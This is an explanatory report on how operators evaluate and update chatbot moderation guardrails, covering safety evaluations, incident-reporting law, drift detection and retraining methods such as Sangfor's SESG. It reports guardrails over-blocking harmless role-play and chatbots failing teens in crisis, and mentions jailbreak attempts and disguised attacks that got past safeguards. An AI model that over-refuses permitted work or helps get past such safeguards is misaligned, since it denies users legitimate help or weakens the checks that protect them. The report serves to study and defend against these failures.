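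The tests have also become more realistic. By August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) was reporting results from long conversations in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. This format suits testing for emotional reliance, which can build up over many messages. GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default model for paying users, scored 96.1% on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score is the share of individual responses that follow the policy. At 96.1%, a conversation with 20 responses would have a 55% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. The true figure is probably lower because real failures tend to cluster in certain conversations, but many conversations can still contain a failure even when the score per response is high.

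OpenAI sets a stricter standard on emotional reliance for users under 18. The model shouldn't take part in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results for that model than for GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. The card warns against comparing scores between cards, because policies, graders and test sets change.

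In August 2026, Transluce, an outside research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from several companies. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. These cases are close to the boundary that near-miss examples are meant to mark. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that most evaluations had focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about more ordinary conversations. To help fill it, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, built with more than 80 licensed experts.

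The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) tested more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new teen mode. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering a parent alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

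The institute's results can be consistent with OpenAI's high scores because they measure different things. OpenAI's standard tests run the model without the surrounding safeguards, so they can't show whether a parent would get an alert. Even if a harm is well defined and the model responds well to it, that is of limited use to a parent who never gets the alert.

### When the law requires a report

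The main reporting laws apply to particular incidents, so confirming a new category of harm does not by itself trigger them. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Chen and colleagues note that the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Serious incidents include a death or serious harm to health that an AI system led to, even indirectly, so a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers 10 days to make a first report after they learn that their model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health.

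California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much less of what a moderation team is likely to find. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Emotional reliance would almost never qualify, but a confirmed case of help with a biological weapon might. Because both duties fall on the developer, an operator that uses another company's model needs to know whom to contact there before it finds such a case.

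## Deciding whether a moderation model's training data is out of date

After confirming that a pattern is harmful, an operator needs to know whether its moderation model already catches it. If the model misses it, the training data may be out of date, but a wrong threshold or a change in the language model can cause similar errors.

Training data is out of date when a model trained on it makes too many errors on current traffic, so the operator has to measure recall and the false-positive rate on recent conversations. The age of the data is a poor substitute for these measurements. In tests by Xin and colleagues, a toxicity classifier's recall fell much less on newer comments than on a different kind of comment. They set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in data like its training data. It still caught 84.5% in newer comments from the same source, but only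 71.1% in DynaHate, which was collected to be hard for classifiers.

Some harms change quickly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used one month of data from 2023 to train a detector of attempts to get past chatbots' safeguards. The share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Old examples can still be useful even when a model needs new ones. *ParsHate* (2026) reports tests on Persian hate speech from 2013 to 2022. A model trained on recent posts did worse on earlier ones, and training on all years together gave steadier results than training on any single year. An operator that deleted examples just because they were old could lose recall on harms that still occur.

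### Why a good benchmark score can mislead

The guardrail that Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026 had an F1 of 86.29 on Aegis, a public safety benchmark. On test sets that Ming and colleagues built mainly from live traffic, it scored 52.42 on gambling and 21.56 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. They tested eight open guardrails on the same sets:

| Guardrail | Aegis | Territorial sovereignty | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling | Role-play |
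|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sangfor, March 2026 | 86.3 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 87.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 50.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 87.9 | 14.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.5 | 21.2 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.2 | 0.9 | 66.7 | 28.8 | 68.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 41.6 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 34.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.8 | 0.1 | 63.8 | 8.6 | 47.9 |
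| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 83.6 | 0.7 | 62.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 85.7 | 10.6 | 88.8 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| Flagging everything | not given | 69.4 | 82.1 | 64.2 | 79.7 |

The last row shows the score for flagging everything, which follows from the share of harmful items in each set. A guardrail that did this would be useless, yet none of the guardrails beat that score on territorial sovereignty, and only two did on gambling. Sangfor's 84.1 on role-play is only 4.4 points above the 79.7 for flagging everything.

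A model's score on a fixed benchmark also barely rises when the model improves on a harm the benchmark doesn't cover. By the sixth update, Sangfor's score on territorial sovereignty had risen by almost 78 points, while its score on Aegis had risen by about two.

Benchmarks aren't much help in choosing between guardrails either. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 language models on four ordinary hate-speech benchmarks and on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, scored year by year. The correlations between each benchmark's ranking and the Reddit ranking ran from −0.28 to −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. None of the four was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the benchmarks gave no useful indication of which models did best on the Reddit posts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*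 (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard 8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public sources but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, which may also have been harder.

Sangfor's test sets have the opposite bias. Ming and colleagues describe them as harmful cases the guardrail let through, harmless traffic it flagged, and some harmless cases staff wrote to test the boundary. That description must be incomplete, because the March version caught 97% of the harmful role-play cases. Still, choosing test cases by a model's mistakes makes that model look worse than it is in normal use. The sets are good evidence that the gaps exist, but they can't be used to estimate what share of harmful live traffic the guardrail missed.

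### Language and local policy

Language accounts for part of the open guardrails' poor performance. According to *TWGuard* (2026), ShieldGemma's training data is mainly English and Llama Guard supports eight languages. Sangfor's traffic mixes Chinese and English.

But language can't explain all of the low scores on territorial sovereignty. YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored 96.0 and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 95.6 on CHi-S, a Chinese safety benchmark, so both clearly handle Chinese. Yet on territorial sovereignty they scored only 10.6 and 21.2.

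Local policy probably explains much of the rest. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of 31 harm categories based on Chinese regulations, including risks that existing guardrail taxonomies leave out. Its guardrail had an F1 of 89.8 on the paper's own test set, while the best alternative had about 77. Four language models from Chinese organisations voted on whether each item was harmful, so the gap partly measures how well each guardrail fits one set of rules.

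If an operator's own policy allows false claims about territory, a low score on the territorial-sovereignty set wouldn't be a sign that the moderation model's training data is out of date.

### Distance and disagreement

The easiest test is to measure how far current traffic lies from the training data, which requires no labels. For example, if the share of live conversations above Sangfor's novelty threshold rises from 2% in April to 6% in June, traffic has moved away from the training data. The guardrail may still handle the unfamiliar conversations well, so this shift alone doesn't show that it is making more errors.

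Monitoring the moderation model's scores has the same weakness. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a score monitor on simulated streams of prompts. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. But the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so a classifier that classified every new prompt correctly would also have set off the alarm.

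For a modest extra cost, the operator can run a stronger reviewer model on a random sample of recent conversations and count how often it disagrees with the moderation model. This may work because, according to evidence cited in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), models disagree with each other more on data that makes them fail. But disagreement can also rise when nothing is wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) gives an example in which a second classifier, trained to disagree with the original wherever possible, raises a false alarm even though the original is still perfect on the new data.

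People should therefore read a sample of the disagreements to see which model was right. If the reviewer model is usually right and most of the disagreements concern one subject, the operator has a good idea of which examples to collect. As with self-assessment, this comparison doesn't reveal harms that both models miss.

The reviewer also needs testing, because a newer or more general model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three small general-purpose models judged whether responses were harmful. Their recall against human labels ranged from 6% to 65%, compared with 97% for a specialised classifier.

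*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects for a reviewer's errors using the same method as the corrected flag rate described earlier, which divides by recall minus the false-positive rate. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator divides by 0.79, so any error in the share that the reviewer flags grows by about a quarter. The weakest judge had a recall of 5.9%, and its other scores imply a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. With that judge, the operator would divide by 0.053, which would make the same error about 19 times as large.

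### Test sets sorted by date

An operator can also keep a labelled test set for each month or quarter and run the current moderation model on all of them. If recall is lower only on the recent sets, the traffic has probably changed. If it has dropped on the old sets too, the moderation model or its settings have changed, because the old conversations are the same.

These sets can draw on customer reports and red-team exercises, which makes it easier to collect a few hundred harmful items, but recall on them may differ from recall in live traffic. The operator should also collect the sets in the same way each time. If the March set came from random audits and the June set came from customers' complaints about missed harm, recall would appear to fall sharply even if the model had not gotten worse.

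F1 depends on how common harmful content is, so the operator should compare recall and false-positive rates instead. On Di Bonaventura and colleagues' Reddit posts, GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 76 in 2017 to 60 in 2022, but hateful posts also became rarer in the test data. One small model never correctly flagged a hateful post. If it labelled every post harmless, its other scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. GPT-4o's recall would then have been about 81% in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. Most of the fall in F1 would therefore have come from hateful posts becoming rarer.

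### Recall on audit samples

The most expensive test, measuring recall on audit samples, is also the most direct. To compare recall in two periods, r₁ and r₂, with n₁ and n₂ harmful items, it can use

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

If nothing has changed, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 80%. With 300 harmful items in each period, z is 0.10 / 0.029, or about 3.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 50 items in each period, z is 0.10 / 0.071, or about 1.4, so the same fall could easily be noise. With that few items, an operator would detect a true fall of this size only about 29% of the time.

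Those counts include only harmful items. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random conversations to find 300 harmful ones. Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily turns up more harmful ones, but it improves the estimate of recall less than you would expect from their number. The stratified audit described earlier found 86 harmful conversations, but its estimate of recall was only about as precise as one based on 13 harmful conversations drawn at random.

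Sandoval and Topcu had a similar problem when they tested Llama Guard 3. They checked each repair on 300 labelled items, but many were harmless, so the standard error on recall was 3 to 7 percentage points. An operator can pool several months of audits to get more harmful items, but will then take longer to notice a drop in recall.

The false-positive rate is much easier to measure because harmless conversations are plentiful. With 3,000 of them, an operator can estimate a rate of 2% to within about half a percentage point.

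The operator should calculate recall separately for each harm that has enough cases. If gambling makes up 5% of harmful conversations and recall on it drops from 90% to 40%, overall recall falls by only 2.5 points, which hardly any realistic audit would detect.

### Finding the cause before retraining

The direction of the errors is the most useful clue. The March version of Sangfor's guardrail, as described earlier, caught only 42.58% of gambling requests and wrongly flagged 66.87% of harmless role-play. In numbers of test items:

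| | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gambling | 205 of 357 | 71 of 399 |
| Role-play | 33 of 1,260 | 430 of 643 |

The guardrail treated role-play itself as a sign of harm, so its training data needed examples of harmless role-play. More examples of harmful role-play would do little good and might make the over-blocking worse.

The guardrail was nearly as bad at separating harmful from harmless requests in role-play as in gambling. The gap between its recall and its false-positive rate, which measures this ability, was 31 points on role-play and 25 on gambling. Its F1 scores of 84 on role-play and 52 on gambling make the difference look much larger.

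Different causes leave different patterns:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false positives rise or fall together, on old test sets as well as new ones | A threshold gone wrong | Reset the threshold |
| Recall on a known harm is lower for recent cases than for older ones | Too few recent examples of that harm | Add recent harmful examples, and harmless ones that resemble them |
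| The model misses one kind of harm even in plain words, and reviewers can't find a category for it | A missing category | Define the category and create examples |
| Reviewers applying the current rules reject old labels on unchanged conversations | A changed policy | Relabel the affected examples, then retrain |
| Errors on responses jump after a language-model update, while errors on prompts stay the same | A changed language model | Fix or roll back the language model if its responses are worse; otherwise add examples of its new style |

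Several of these can happen at once, so the operator should start with the checks that cost least.

**Thresholds.** The operator can use the raw scores from a recent audit to look for another threshold that restores acceptable error rates. Xin and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. Among those that caught at least 85% of toxic comments, they kept the one with the highest average F1 across toxic and harmless comments. If no threshold works, the scores no longer separate harmful from harmless conversations well enough, and the model needs new training data.

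The operator can find an accidental change in the settings by rerunning a fixed set of stored conversations and measuring the share of outcomes that differ from last time. *RADE* (2026) proposes this share as a standard check between versions of a system. Staff should inspect the conversations whose outcomes changed, though a change isn't necessarily a fault.

**Missing categories.** A taxonomy can list a harm that the training data doesn't fully cover. Sangfor's ten broad categories already included violations of territorial sovereignty, under national security, but the examples under that heading didn't include the kind of misinformation that appeared in customers' traffic. The operator should therefore search the training examples as well as the list of categories.

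A policy change can make training data out of date even when the posts stay the same. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, collected 50,000 posts for a test of hostility between men and women on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, and 10,000 of them had a different label after a policy change. A model that had learned the old labels perfectly would be wrong on a fifth of the set. Adding new examples without correcting the old ones would teach the model two contradictory rules. The 20% may not be typical of live traffic, and since the labels have four levels of risk, some posts may only have moved from one level of harm to another.

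A policy can also gain a rule that the classifier never learned. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Two of their three classifiers had no training on such a rule. On one dataset, those two had recall about 12 points lower for the new rule than for the rules they had learned.

Some moderation models read embeddings produced by the language model instead of the text itself. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that such systems usually assume the embeddings stay stable when the developer updates the language model. If the embeddings change, the classifier can fail even on conversations identical to its training examples. Leong describes earlier work in which small changes of this kind ruined a classifier's accuracy while its confidence stayed high. The remedy is to retrain the classifier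 on embeddings from the new version, though the old conversations and labels may still be good.

### When an update is worth its cost

Even if the training data is out of date, an immediate update may not be worthwhile. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of retraining, c, against the cost of one error, e, and the number of predictions in each period, N:

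α = c / (eN)

Retraining is worthwhile if the reductions in error rate, summed over the periods before the next update, exceed α. Regol and colleagues found that systems that respond to every shift alarm by retraining will retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

Suppose 400 of a service's million weekly conversations contain harmful gambling requests. The moderation model catches 43% of these, and staff expect an update to raise that to 90%. They value the harm from each missed request at $20, and an update costs $5,000. Counting only the harmful requests as predictions, α is 5,000 / (20 × 400), or 0.625. The update would lower the error rate by 0.47, so it would pay for itself in 0.625 / 0.47, or about 1.3, weeks.

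This leaves out false positives and the risk that the update goes wrong. A fuller rule is to update now if

T × (A − B) > c + pL

Here T is the number of weeks until the next planned update, A is the weekly value of the extra harm caught, and B is the weekly cost of any extra false positives. The chance of a bad update is p, and L is the loss if it happens. With T at eight weeks and other invented figures:

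| | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 188 more harmful requests caught a week, at $20 each | $3,760 |
| B | 100 more harmless conversations flagged a week, at $2 each | $200 |
| T × (A − B) | Eight weeks | $28,480 |
| c | Staff time and computing | $5,000 |
| pL | A 10% chance of wrongly flagging 1% of traffic for two days | $571 |

The benefit is about five times the cost of $5,571, so the operator should update now. If the next planned update were only a week away, the operator should wait, because an early update takes about 1.6 weeks to pay for itself.

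The severity figure is the hardest to justify, so it helps to find the value at which the decision changes. Here, updating is worthwhile if a missed request does more than about $5 of harm, so staff don't need to agree on whether the right figure is $10 or $40.

The same approach shows whether more labelling would help. If the 43% came from only 50 harmful items, true recall could plausibly be from 29% to 57%. Even at 57%, the benefit would be $19,520, so there is no reason to delay for a larger audit.

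A statistically clear fall, however, may not justify an early update. Suppose recall on these requests had fallen from 90% to 80%, with 300 harmful items in each period. The operator could be almost certain that the fall was real. An update that restored recall would catch 40 more requests a week. Over eight weeks, that is worth $4,800 after accounting for the extra false positives, which is less than the cost of updating early, so the operator would be right to wait.

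Over-blocking can also justify an update, even one that lowers recall. Suppose the service has 1,000 harmless role-play conversations a week and 100 harmful ones. If an update cut the false-positive rate from 67% to 5%, the model would block 620 fewer harmless conversations a week, a benefit worth $1,240. If recall fell from 97% to 95%, the model would miss two more harmful conversations a week, at a cost of $40. The net benefit over eight weeks would be $9,600.

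The chance of a bad update may be higher than 10%. When Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on a harm it kept missing, its recall rose by an average of 6.3 points, but in four of five runs it blocked too many harmless items to meet their standard. At an 80% chance of failure, the total cost in the gambling example would be $9,571. Updating would still be the better choice in that example, but not in the role-play example, where the cost would almost exactly cancel the benefit.

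The decision also depends on how much work a repair takes. Sandoval and Topcu first retrain a small add-on that corrects the classifier's verdicts, and they fine-tune the classifier only if that fails. In 79 of 100 simulated shifts, the retrained add-on met their standard, using a median of 600 labels. But it improved recall in only 44 of those 79 cases, so some of the alarms may not have needed any repair.

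If a harm could kill someone, the operator shouldn't wait for a calculation to justify an update. It can send every conversation on the subject to staff or a stronger reviewer model while it prepares the update, which takes 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor.

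## Updating the moderation model and testing the update

An operator whose moderation model misses a new harm can change a threshold, add another model or retrain the existing one. The first two can take effect within hours, but neither fixes every kind of error. Any of the three can also break something that used to work, so the operator has to test the update before relying on it.

### Moving the threshold

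Setting a new threshold takes very little work once reviewers have labelled a recent sample. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless conversations, and raising it does the opposite. Changing the threshold works well if harmful conversations still score higher than harmless ones.

Lowering the threshold can't help with a harm that the model doesn't detect at all. If gambling requests get the same scores as ordinary traffic, a threshold low enough to catch half of them also flags half of everything else. On a service with a million conversations a day, that is about 500,000 flags daily.

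### Giving the classifier a written policy

A trained classifier learns the operator's policy only from labelled examples, so adding a rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that instead take the policy as input with each conversation and return a verdict with their reasoning. To cover gambling, staff write a definition like the bank's and add it to the policy.

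OpenAI trained the original in-house version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under a given policy. The company recommends the approach when a harm is new or changing, when there are too few examples to train on, and when a slower answer is acceptable. OpenAI often starts with a strict policy for a new product and relaxes it after learning the real risks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two main limits of the approach. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and the reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute.

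OpenAI saves money in areas such as biology and self-harm by running the reasoning model only on conversations that small, fast classifiers pick out as relevant. This can bring the original problem back for a new harm. If the small classifier wasn't trained on gambling, it may not pass gambling requests on, and the reasoning model can't apply the written policy to requests it never receives. Even if each stage catches 90% of the cases it receives, the two together catch only 81%.

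How reliably these models follow a policy depends on how complicated it is. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 artificial conversations, each paired with three policies. The first had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total, and the third expressed similar rules in invented terminology. A model passed only if it named exactly the rules that a conversation broke:

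| | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The test is strict. If errors were independent, a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time would name the exact set in about 37% of cases. An operator that only needs to know whether a conversation breaks any rule should get better results. But the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is still a reason to worry about exceptions, and the bank's gambling definition has several.

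Checking one rule at a time, together with the relevant exceptions, removes most of that collapse but turns one check into about 29. For a single new harm, a short separate policy seems better than adding another page to a long one.

A written policy can also have little effect on the output of a model that takes it as input. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting that rule from the policy and running the classifier again, so that the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases, while a general model half its size did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard was probably relying on what it had learned in training about which conversations look bad. Operators can run the same test on a new rule. If deleting the rule barely changes which conversations are flagged,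 it has little effect on the model's decisions.

Smaller successors may cost less to run. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents policy-reading models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.30% of the time on one test of custom policies and 71.82% on another, so its accuracy may depend a lot on the policies an operator writes.

### Adding a specialist

Operators can also leave the old model unchanged and train a small new one for the new harm. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such a system, RouteGuard, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. A router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist models, such as those for cybersecurity or physical harm, or to none if the conversation looks safe. To cover a new area, the operator trains a new specialist and retrains the router on a sample of data from every area, leaving the existing specialists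 unchanged.

In one experiment, the researchers introduced the five areas one after another. Single models fine-tuned on each new area in turn got worse at identifying the type of harm, while RouteGuard mostly kept its accuracy. RouteGuard had an advantage, though, because the researchers retrained its router on 20% of the data from all areas, including the old ones.

RouteGuard barely beat a stronger baseline, a single model trained on all the data at once. The best version of RouteGuard had an average F1 of 71.0 over 15 categories of harm, compared with 70.5 for the best single model. For telling harmful from harmless content, the scores were 91.5 and 91.4. RouteGuard's advantage was larger on data from two sources that none of the models had trained on. On that data, its F1 for naming the category, calculated over all cases together, was 53, compared with 46 for the best single model tested.

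The main reason to add a specialist is that doing so leaves the others unchanged. The weak point is the router, because the system labels a conversation safe if the router doesn't send it to any specialist. This is a particular risk for harmful conversations in ordinary language, which the router might fail to flag.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. A cheap version called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, the model uses

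W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 768 and r = 8, W has 589,824 weights, but B and A together have only 12,288, about 2% as many.

DriftGuard updates its toxicity classifier in this way, with 800 recent examples. Xin and colleagues aimed for a set made up of 35% toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, 25% likely misses that attack people's identity, 25% harmless comments it was likely to flag, and 15% comments it was unsure about. The classifier's recall on DynaHate rose from 71.07% to 85.23%.

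Some of this gain probably came from changing the threshold. Xin and colleagues set the old model's threshold on its original kind of data. They set the updated model's threshold on DynaHate comments, aiming for a recall of 85%, which it achieved. They didn't report how the old model would have performed with a threshold chosen the same way.

The other reported figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 63% to 71% after training. If the operator had kept the old model and randomly flagged about half of the comments it let through, recall would also have reached 85%, with a false-positive rate of about 81%. Adjusting the old model's threshold should do at least as well as random flagging, so the training lowered the false-positive rate by at most about ten points at the same recall. The updated classifier is still poor. It was right about 60% of the time, and flagging every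 comment would have been right about 55%.

Xin and colleagues also compared their selection with 800 random examples, half of them toxic. That baseline is doubtful. On any one test set,

missed share = (1 − recall) × harmful share

so each row for the same dataset should imply the same harmful share:

| | Recall | Missed comments, as a share of all | Implied harmful share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DynaHate, no update | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55% |
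| DynaHate, random examples | 81.7% | 7.9% | **43%** |
| DynaHate, selected examples | 85.2% | 8.1% | 55% |
| Civil Comments, no update | 84.5% | 7.7% | 50% |
| Civil Comments, random examples | 85.0% | 5.0% | **33%** |
| Civil Comments, selected examples | 87.8% | 6.1% | 50% |

Averaging over several training runs can't explain the mismatch, because the formula holds for averages too. If the baseline's recall figures are right, careful selection beat random examples on both datasets. But if the baseline's missed shares are right, its recall was about 86% on DynaHate and 90% on Civil Comments, and random examples did better on both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether careful selection was worth the effort.

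Fine-tuning also risks spoiling what the model already does well, as happened to the single models in the RouteGuard experiment.

### Choosing a remedy

Full retraining starts again from a general language model and trains it on all the old and new data. This changes the model the most, so it needs the most testing. The computing can be cheap for a small model. Training Sangfor's model takes about six hours on eight H100 chips, or 48 chip-hours, which would cost less than $150 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

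| Remedy | What the operator needs | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | A recent labelled sample | A harm that scores like ordinary traffic |
| Written policy | A clear definition, and a larger model to apply it | Conversations that a cheaper first filter doesn't pass on |
| Specialist and router | Examples of the new harm, some old data, and another model to run | Conversations that the router sends to nobody |
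| Light fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples | Old labels that contradict the new policy, unless it corrects them first |
| Full retraining | All the training data, and tests for every known harm | A vague definition or wrong labels |

A written policy can be combined with retraining. A bank could start using a written gambling policy the day staff agree on the definition, and accept the extra cost for a week while it retrains its small model. Conversations flagged under the policy can become training examples once reviewers have checked them.

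### How Sangfor retrains its guardrail

SESG, the system behind Sangfor's guardrail, automates most of full retraining. Ming and colleagues describe a round as follows:

1. **Evidence.** Security staff confirm that the guardrail misses something, whether a customer or the novelty score brought it to light. They write a description of the harm, including where its boundary lies, and attach at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
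2. **Generation.** Three language models write about 4,000 new items, half harmful and half harmless, usually split between Chinese and English. For a new category such as gambling, every harmless item is a near miss on the same topic. For a known harm in a new form, the system rewrites plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 in that form. Most of the harmless ones are ordinary requests, so the guardrail learns that the form alone isn't harmful. Generation takes about five hours.
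3. **Checks.** A model checks each item's format and label, and whether the batch covers what it should. Faulty items go back for repair.
4. **Selection.** The current guardrail classifies every item eight times. An item is "hard" if the guardrail is ever wrong about it or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard items and a smaller number of easy ones. Together with the checks, this takes about three hours.
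5. **Training.** A new guardrail trains from the base model on everything SESG has kept from this round and earlier ones. Because it doesn't build on the last version, staff can discard a bad round completely.
6. **Decision.** SESG releases the new version if its F1 on the new harm is at least 95 and no earlier scenario has fallen by more than 5 points. If the new score is below 90, it generates fresh data. Anything in between gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed harms more than false alarms and takes about eight hours. After a second failure, staff take over.

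For gambling, for example, the reported totals imply that about 1,520 harmful items and 560 harmless ones were hard. More of the hard items were harmful because the guardrail mostly erred by letting gambling requests through. SESG then adds easy items equal to 25% of the hard ones in the class the guardrail handles badly, and 50% in the class it handles well. That adds 380 easy harmful items and 280 easy harmless ones, bringing the total to 2,740 including the hard items.

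Ming and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing from the same 4,000:

| Training items for gambling | Number | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All items | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard items only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| More easy items on the badly handled side | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| SESG's selection | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

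Training only on mistakes clearly made the guardrail worse. With only these hard items, it flagged about 35 of the 399 harmless test items, compared with six under SESG's selection. DriftGuard's 800 examples are also mostly hard, so adding some easy ones might help.

The evidence that selecting items works better than using all 4,000 is much weaker. The model trained on the selection caught seven more harmful items and raised two fewer false alarms, and the two methods scored practically the same on role-play. The main benefit of selection is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round.

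One of the role-play figures also looks wrong. The paper reports an F1 of 89.37 with hard items only, which is identical to the recall. The error rates imply an F1 of about 94, so leaving out easy items lowered the role-play F1 by about five points, not the reported nine.

### How well it worked

A round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. Timing starts when staff confirm a problem. If a bank takes three weeks to notice that its chatbot helps people gamble, updating the model in 16 hours instead of 60 reduces the total delay by less than a tenth.

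From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new scenarios by itself. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor and two rounds failed. Customers who use those languages may also be the ones other guardrails serve worst. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet learn a harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as emotional reliance.

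Ming and colleagues were evaluating Sangfor's own product. Two of them work at Sangfor, and Sangfor's staff confirmed the threats and helped build the test sets. They give detailed scores for only six of the 15 scenarios, but they have published the test sets, so outsiders can check those results. The guardrail also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets reproduced from other researchers' attacks, which SESG had not trained on. All three involve known harms in new forms. There is no similar outside test for gambling or either kind of misinformation.

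AdaptiveGuard, the other system that updates itself, did worse than SESG on all six scenarios. On the four where its detector triggered, it finished about 3 to 12 points behind, even though Ming and colleagues gave it all the new examples SESG had generated. They attribute the gap to its lighter LoRA training, which seems plausible, but they didn't test SESG with LoRA while keeping everything else the same.

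### Testing old harms and near misses

Before release, the new version should run on a test set for every harm the old one could detect, along with harmless items that resemble each. SESG's limit of 5 points is a reasonable start, but it applies only to the change from the previous version. A scenario could lose 5 points at every update and be down 30 after six. This did not happen at Sangfor, where every scenario stayed within 1.5 points of the score at which it first passed. Comparing each version with the best earlier score as well would prevent such a gradual decline.

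Both versions should classify the same items, because the comparison is then much more sensitive. Suppose there are 400 harmful items, and recall falls from 95% to 92%. Treated as two separate samples, the fall gives a z of about 1.7, which could be chance. Now suppose that the new version misses 18 items that the old one caught and catches six that the old one missed. Only those 24 items matter, and

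z = (18 − 6) / √(18 + 6) ≈ 2.4

so the new version has probably become worse.

Updates should also be tested on harms the model hasn't learned yet. The reinforcement-learning stage that raised Sangfor's role-play score from 93.46 to 98.44 also lowered its score from 73.19 to 68.67 on a different disguise that the model had not yet been trained on. SESG's release rule does not account for such changes because it covers only the new scenario and earlier ones.

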